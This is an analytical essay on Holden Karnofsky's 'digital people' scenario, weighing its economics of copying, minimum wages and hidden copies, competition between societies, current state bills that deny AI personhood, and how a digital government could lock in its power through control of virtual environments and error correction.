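The FAQ includes a rule that might slow the fall to subsistence. In Karnofsky's deliberately optimistic scenario, each new digital person must start with a prepaid server contract, which he suggests should last at least until 100 years after the birth of the biological original. Digital people may copy themselves only if they can similarly guarantee the copy a reasonably long life.

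For a copy of a 40-year-old, the rule would mean 60 years of computing, which costs 6,000 at 100 a year, ignoring interest. A full-speed copy created for a single year's work would therefore be very expensive. But over a 60-year career, the cost is again 100 a year, so the wage for long-term workers could still fall to about the same level.

Cheaper hardware would weaken the rule further. If the cost of running a person halved every year, 60 years of computing would cost just under 200 (100 + 50 + 25 and so on). So the guarantee would be cheapest in economies where copying is fastest. A copy could also agree to run slowly for most of the contract. If hardware costs are proportional to speed, as Hanson estimates, 59 years at a thousandth of normal speed would cost about 6. To prevent this, regulators would have to guarantee a minimum speed as well as a number of years.

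Copying may be limited more by the scenario's assumption that copies have their own rights and owe nothing to their creators. An investor who paid for a copy could not count on a share of its wages. Some people would still make copies because they wanted more of themselves to exist. Others would trust their copies to repay them, and someone who reliably keeps promises has good reason to expect the same of her copy. People whose copies repaid them could finance many more copies than people whose copies did not, so over time the population would contain more and more of these reliable people.

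The rule would therefore slow the fall in wages without stopping it. It would still protect existing copies, because someone with decades of prepaid computing could turn down a bad job without dying for lack of work. The difficulty would come when the contract ended and they had to pay for a new one at the wages then available. A fixed limit on the number of digital people could stop the fall, but Karnofsky does not propose one, and many of the people in his scenario work on making further population growth possible.

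### Holding wages up by law

Minimum wages would address the problem more directly. Hanson accepts that they could raise pay, but warns that employers would evade them by using hidden copies, and would be more eager to do so as the minimum rose.

Hanson develops the warning in Overcoming Bias' *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, with an example in which a digital person costs $10 a year to create and the market wage is $100. Anyone who secretly copied a worker and forced the copy to work could gain up to $90 a year. To catch them, inspectors might have to keep checking every object large enough to contain a computer. Hanson thinks a "far more robust solution" is to let wages fall to near subsistence, where slavery brings little profit.

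His historical evidence comes from the economist Paul Krugman's account of Russian serfdom. Krugman wrote that serfdom had gradually disappeared in crowded Europe by 1300, because free workers could be hired for little more than subsistence. In Russia, gunpowder weakened the steppe nomads and opened vast lands to settlement. Labour became scarce relative to land, which would have raised wages, so landowners tried to stop the peasants from leaving.

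Low wages would reduce the incentive to enslave digital people but not remove it. In the accountant example, the competitive wage was 200 and the hardware cost 100. A thief who stole a trained accountant's file would avoid the training cost and could save about 100 a year, even though the accountant was living at subsistence. Hanson does expect people to guard against mind theft. If Caplan is right about fear, forced workers might also produce more than free ones, which would make slavery profitable at any wage. Under Hanson's solution, every free worker would also have to accept an income close to the cost of keeping a slave, and many people would prefer to pay for the inspections instead.

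### Rival societies

Even if one society limited copying and enforced the limit well, its neighbours might not. If both started with the same output, and the restrained society doubled its output every two years while an unrestrained one doubled every year, the second would be about 1,000 times larger after 20 years. Hanson told io9 that places with rules friendly to digital workers would "soon dominate the world". A limit on copying would directly slow the growth of the workforce. Not every regulation is a handicap, though, and Hanson expects rules that encourage innovation to spread.

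Assadi's historical example is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but the same land fed more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, farming spread across nearly the whole world, although few people would have chosen that result. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

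Karnofsky also gives reasons to doubt that competition would push digital people down to subsistence. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which he considers a competitive disadvantage, and they have not disappeared. But he suspects that the freedom to keep such policies may be temporary. Technology now changes too quickly for competition to eliminate every disadvantageous practice, and incomes are far above subsistence. If progress eventually slows, competition would have more time to eliminate these practices, and population growth could bring incomes down to subsistence.

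Hanson made this point directly against Karnofsky in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, published the same day as Karnofsky's main post. He was disputing the claim that rulers could use virtual environments to stay in power for billions of years. He objected that Karnofsky treated the digital world as an afterlife, separate from the work that sustains it. In a competitive world, Hanson argued, digital people would build the computers, supply the energy and write the code, and most of them would have to work most of the time to survive. A government that made them act out a fantasy, or spent heavily on spies, would lose to others that avoided those costs. Resetting people to an earlier state would also be expensive, because the restored workers would know only the old economy.

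Hanson allowed two exceptions: a world government with no outside competitors, and a place that is much easier to defend than to attack. A commenter under the post, apparently Karnofsky, agreed that lock-in would be a greater worry in such conditions. The commenter added that a ruler could reset people's minds while keeping the results of their research, which would reduce the disadvantage of lock-in.

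Karnofsky returned to the exchange in November 2021. In Karnofsky's *Weak point in "most important century"*, he concedes that competition between societies is the source of change that technology seems least likely to remove. He then gives three reasons why it might end anyway:

- The first developer of AI that automates research might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months and take control of the Earth. There is no sign of rivals elsewhere in the galaxy.
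- The major powers, aware of this danger, might divide up the galaxy and commit themselves never to encroach on one another.
- Space settlements might be much easier to defend than to attack.

These points answer the threat of attack better than they answer Hanson's economic argument. Strong defences could protect a restrained society's own territory, but its rivals could still outgrow it and claim the rest of space. An enforceable division of the galaxy would prevent that too. Each government could then limit copying without losing space to rivals, but if it chose not to, competition within its territory could still push wages down.

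Assadi arrives at almost the same list. He argues that a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or a strong defensive advantage could each prevent an evolutionary future. If such a future is inevitable without any of them, it is at least as likely as the absence of all three. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no world government forms, a 50% chance that coordination then also fails, and a 50% chance that defence is then too weak. The minimum probability would be one in eight. These numbers are only illustrative, but anyone who dismisses the danger must be very confident about at least one of the three conditions. The assumption that an evolutionary future is inevitable without these safeguards is open to question, though, because Assadi himself gives examples of disadvantageous practices that survive.

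Bostrom puts more weight on central control. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he argued that beings who spend resources on anything they enjoy could lose out to beings who spend everything on survival and reproduction. He thought only a "singleton" could reliably prevent this in the long run, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, such as a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a stable alliance of leading powers. The term therefore covers Assadi's world government and probably the strongest forms of coordination, but not a world of independent societies that are safe behind their own defences.

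Hanson doubts that central control would last. In *Will Design Escape Selection?*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that the complex structures people build to override competition consistently decay. He expects that a world government strong enough to manage competition would block interstellar colonisation, because distant colonies would threaten its control, and would then slowly decay, taking civilisation into decline with it. This is a serious objection to relying on a singleton, but Hanson is generalising from institutions whose leaders age and die, and Karnofsky's digital rulers would not have to do either.

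## Who controls a digital society, and whether it could become permanent

A digital person would see, hear and feel only what a computer sent them. Whoever ran their virtual environment would choose those signals, and so would have more power over them than any jailer has over a human prisoner.

The main Cold Takes post describes a bad and a good version of a digital society. In the bad one, anyone who owns a server may run whatever they like on it, including a copy of any person. People might experiment on copies of themselves or force the copies to work. They might also publish the file, and then anyone with a server could make and abuse more copies. In the good version, digital people control their own environment, or somebody who cares about them does. They need never feel hunger, disease or disabling pain. Today, Karnofsky points out, cancer makes people suffer even if everyone in the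 world would prefer that it didn't. Physical coercion can also be impossible in the good version, because the software has no way to send anyone the signals of a punch or a gunshot.

### Legal protection on someone else's server

In the optimistic scenario of the Cold Takes FAQ, a private company owns the server, but "prescient regulation" makes the digital people full legal persons and not the company's property. Besides the prepaid hosting contract, they have these protections:

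- They must know that they are digital and how to contact important people. At first, only adults may have themselves copied.
- Their first environment must have ample virtual food and water and no violence, and they start with some money in a bank account.
- The server's owner may not make significant changes to the environment without their consent.
- The owner must stop running anyone who asks to stop existing.

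Karnofsky says little about who would enforce these rules. A digital person's complaint to an inspector would pass through the owner's computers, and the owner could block it or forge a reply. Inspectors would need their own access to the servers, but they would still miss any copies the owner had hidden. In the long run, digital people would probably enforce the rules themselves, since Karnofsky expects them to become the dominant political and military power.

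Some of the rules also need more detail. A right to stop existing would have to include deleting any backups, because otherwise an owner could stop running someone, as the law required, and start a stored backup years later. The consent rule is too strict for a large population. If one resident asks for a change, every other resident it affects must agree, so in a city of a million people a single objector could block almost anything, though the rule is reasonable in a shared house.

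When the hosting contract runs out, the owner may stop running the person. Digital people would still have the rights of a person, but nobody would have a duty to keep them alive. In Karnofsky's scenario, people can pay to move to other environments, which would give those with money some bargaining power. A law, which Karnofsky doesn't propose, could make the owner keep the person's file in storage so that someone else could restart them later.

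### What current law would make of a digital person

American legislators have been moving away from such protections. Since 2022, they have introduced bills in 12 states to deny AI systems legal personhood, declare that they are not conscious, or both, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted such laws. Idaho's, the earliest, was aimed mainly at denying legal rights to animals and the environment, and AI was almost an afterthought.

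The wording would cover mind uploads as well as chatbots. In Tennessee, a "person" no longer includes a software program or any type of machine, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), and a mind upload is a software program. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI to include any software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", which fairly describes an upload. Under that bill, an upload would be nonsentient for all legal purposes and could not hold a bank account. Its earnings would belong to whoever was responsible for running it, and that owner would have to prevent it from harming people but would have no duty to avoid harming it. This is uncomfortably close to Karnofsky's bad case, although the bill's sponsor was presumably not thinking about copied humans.

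Many supporters of these bills want to stop companies from blaming their software for harm. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reported on a Democratic legislator's plan to prevent anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability. Pope Leo XIV (2026) raised a similar objection to AI personhood in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI scientists on 30 October. He said it could obscure human responsibility and leave victims to confront "a faceless entity" (English version quoted in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*).

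The Pope also argued that AI systems have no body, do not experience joy or pain, and do not mature through relationships. This argument fits an upload less well, because an upload would at least remember having a body and going through these experiences. His worry about responsibility would still apply if a company made thousands of copies and then denied responsibility for what they did.

AI Frontiers warns that if digital persons could vote, a single company could create enough of them to dominate an election. It suggests denying them only the dangerous rights, such as voting, and leaving the rest open. That might work for today's AI, but in Karnofsky's future digital people would soon outnumber biological humans, so denying them the vote would disenfranchise most of the population. Giving every new copy a vote, however, would hand power to whoever could afford the most copies. As a compromise,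 a person and all their copies could share one vote, but copies who had lived apart for decades might agree on very little.

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose personhood for current AI systems. They think such systems are unlikely to be conscious and, even if conscious, would be too swarm-like to have the right kind of consciousness for personhood. The swarm argument doesn't transfer easily to a population of temporary copies, which might also seem swarm-like, because each copy would begin with one human's memories and character.

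*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that none of the state laws or bills has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review, and recommends adding one or the other. A later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, so the article overstates the danger when it describes the laws as closing the question permanently. But a repeal would need supporters. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a report on the bills, describes almost no organised opposition to them, and the digital people with the strongest reason to object would have no vote.

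### How a government could make itself permanent

The lock-in scenario in the main Cold Takes post has four steps:

1. A community of digital people forms its own government, after overpowering its old government or getting its consent.
2. The new government turns authoritarian and repeals the basic protections.
3. Its leader gains access to the source code of the virtual environment, or uses robots to alter the server.
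4. The leader makes certain features unchangeable, such as who is in power. If one of them is about to change, the environment blocks the action or resets to an earlier state.

The first step could be easy because the FAQ's regulators deliberately allow large groups to form virtual states that set and change their own rules. After the fourth step, only outsiders could free the inhabitants, by hacking or destroying the server. If digital people had already spread through space, the nearest outsiders might be light-years away and have no interest in trying.

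Resetting a digital society to an earlier state would not reliably protect its leader. Suppose the citizens plot to remove the leader on a Friday, and the environment restores everyone to their state on the previous Monday. With the same grievances and opportunity, they might well form the same plot again, and the society could repeat that week forever. To prevent this, the leader would also have to change something, such as by arresting the plotters or editing their memories. The leader therefore needs to understand why people rebel or have enough surveillance to catch them each time.

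### Five sources of change

Rulers have often wanted to stay in power forever. Karnofsky says competition between societies has stopped them, along with five other sources of change that technology could remove.

Death is the most obvious obstacle to permanent rule. Even a dictator who chooses a successor can't be sure what the successor will do, but a digital ruler need not age or die. The evidence on how much this would matter is mixed. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), a report on whether advanced AI could make institutions permanent, cites Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But it also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, evidently because most dictators fall for other reasons.

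A society's values change as each generation replaces the last, and Karnofsky thinks this turnover has been quite a big driver of change so far. A digital society could fill its available hardware and then stop adding people. His argument is stronger for whole societies than for individual rulers, because no society has ever gone without new generations.

His third source is chaos, by which he means that governments can't monitor or control most of what happens. A government that controlled the server could observe everything, and its leaders could copy themselves to do the monitoring. Finnveden and colleagues emphasise that rulers are also vulnerable because they need soldiers and police, who might join a coup. Copies of the ruler could fill these roles and would be more loyal than most officers, at least at first. But their experiences would diverge, and a copy who had spent 20 years spying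 on dissidents might decide that he should be in charge. The ruler could regularly replace such copies with fresh ones, but would lose whatever the old ones had learned.

Droughts, shortages and other natural events have also brought down governments. Digital people would need few resources beyond energy and hardware, and they could keep backups in many places. The expanding Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in a few billion years, but a society that could travel through space would survive that too.

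Finally, many governments today want to improve their societies rather than preserve them as they are. Karnofsky expects improvements to become harder to find, and some governments might then decide that their society is good enough to preserve. This is his least convincing argument because it shows only that people might stop looking for improvements. A society that had run out of easy improvements could still be making serious moral mistakes.

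Finnveden and colleagues also count new technology as a source of social change. For example, farming encouraged hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. They expect this source of change to end once people have invented every major technology, or earlier if one group becomes so dominant that no invention could help its rivals enough to threaten it. Some critics of Karnofsky's series doubt that the end of invention is near. If several equally large technological revolutions could still follow the arrival of digital people, a government that locked in its power this century would have to survive them all or stop its citizens from making them.

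### What error correction can preserve

Karnofsky's case for stability over billions of years relies on digital error correction. Suppose a computer stores three copies of each bit of a file, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of flipping in a year. At the end of the year, the computer restores any copy that disagrees with the other two. This fails only if at least two copies flip in the same year, which has a probability of about 1 in 3,400. With five copies, the probability falls to about 1 in 100,000, and it keeps falling exponentially with more copies.

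Computers can protect calculations in the same way, by running each part several times and using the most common answer. Finnveden and colleagues report that the extra hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so the method would be practical even for an enormous computation. It assumes that errors are independent. The copies must therefore be far apart, because a meteor could destroy every copy in one building. The method would also fail if an enemy deliberately changed most of the copies.

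Keeping a ruler's values stable is harder than protecting the file, because a ruler who learns anything will also change, and error correction cannot distinguish useful learning from a change in values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing the original mind and waking a fresh copy to judge difficult cases. The copy would need a briefing on a million years of history, and whoever wrote it could influence the verdict, so they would brief several copies in different ways and let them discuss the case. A very cautious institution could also forbid philosophy or halt technological progress to keep new situations rare, though it might then never develop the means to leave Earth.

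Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution taking these precautions could probably eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, though they say they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years if it accepted stagnation. Leaving aside aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. These estimates mainly concern whether such stability is feasible, rather than whether anyone will pursue it. They also assume that the institution already dominates the world and that its builders know how to give AI systems reliable goals.

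A digital society could become permanent even if its rulers didn't plan that far ahead. Digital minds working at high speed could fit centuries of political upheaval into one human lifetime, so leaders might build systems to keep society stable just to survive the next few decades. Once those systems existed, extending them could take little extra effort.

### Whether open societies eventually close

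Karnofsky argues that an open society remains at risk of closing, while even a few years of a closed one could lead to indefinite lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues similarly argue that a society with a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year will almost certainly enter one eventually. With a 10% chance per century, the probability of staying open is 35% after 1,000 years and about 0.5% after 5,000. If political life also moved a thousand times faster, those 5,000 years would pass in five calendar years.

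The conclusion changes if the chance declines. Suppose it starts at 10% and halves every century because open societies learn how to protect themselves. The chance of staying open for ever is then about 81%. But Finnveden and colleagues observe that safeguards that worked so well for so long would themselves be a mild form of lock-in. A society that stayed open for a billion years must have permanently fixed at least the rule that nobody may close it.

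The argument also assumes that closed societies never reopen. If each had a 1% chance of reopening per century, while open ones still had a 10% chance of closing, about 91% of societies would be closed in the long run, but the average closure would last 10,000 years rather than forever. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, a closed society would have to keep its chance of reopening below about one in 14 million per century. Good engineering might achieve that for stored data, but nobody has experience of a political system that reliable. The claim that closed societies would never reopen is therefore much less well supported than the claim that they could last far longer than today's dictatorships.

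### Three long-run futures

Karnofsky later called his original treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and divided the possible futures into three:

- **Chosen lock-in:** governments decide which features of their societies to fix, and fix them.
- **Predictable competition:** no government can fix anything, because rivals might attack it. The most ambitious and hardest-working digital people spread through most of the galaxy and do little except compete for resources.
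- **True dynamism:** the future stays free and unpredictable, perhaps because people have taken measures to prevent the other two.

Karnofsky argues that if all three outcomes are possible, and this century determines which one happens, it could be the most important century of all. That would hold even if the outcome were true dynamism, because choosing to keep the future open would have shaped everything afterwards.

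Almost any outcome would then support his conclusion, so it depends mainly on the assumption that the choice falls in this century. He bases that assumption on his reasons for expecting advanced AI soon, and lock-in doesn't strengthen them. If the choice came 10,000 years later, the same three futures would make a different century the most important. Karnofsky says he is "far from confident" in this part of the series. He thinks most of the series' message would still hold without lock-in, because humans would still have only one chance to shape the handover to a world run by digital people or AI.

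Karnofsky may not need a claim as strong as lock-in. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research institute Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) argues that people today can have a lasting influence on how good the future is, in ways other than preventing extinction. In the essay on persistence, he attributes this to greater control over the future and less disruption, and concludes that persistent path-dependence is likely soon. Early choices could then make some futures much more likely than others without settling every detail.

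In a rough calculation, MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of survival and that a surviving civilisation would achieve only 10% of the value it could. Guaranteeing survival would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%. The second gain is 36 times as large, but it depends on the improvements lasting. MacAskill considers the difficulty of achieving such improvements the strongest argument against his view.

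### Using lock-in to protect rights

Karnofsky finds lock-in frightening by default, but the Cold Takes post also allows for a good version. The virtual environment could block attempts to establish a dictatorship or remove basic rights, just as it would block elections in the bad version. This would greatly benefit copies who had no other defence against the server's owner.

The people who write the rules could lock in their mistakes. If European governments had permanently fixed their best understanding of rights in 1800, women would still be unable to vote. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest institutions that resist every kind of change except a few approved ones, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. MacAskill goes further and thinks committing to any particular vision of the ideal future would be a great mistake, because we have almost no idea what the best futures would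 be like. He would aim for "viatopia", a state in which society has little risk of catastrophe, many moral views can flourish, and people can still choose among many futures.

On this view, the best candidates for permanent protection are rights that let people correct other mistakes. Digital people could lock in the right to leave a virtual environment, to communicate with people outside it, and to keep their memories unless they agree to a change. A majority could still revise nearly everything else. Even these rules would need careful design, because a dictator who replaced the list of protected rights with a list of protected rulers could use the software that enforces it to block all later changes. No single person or owner of a single server should therefore be able to edit that list.
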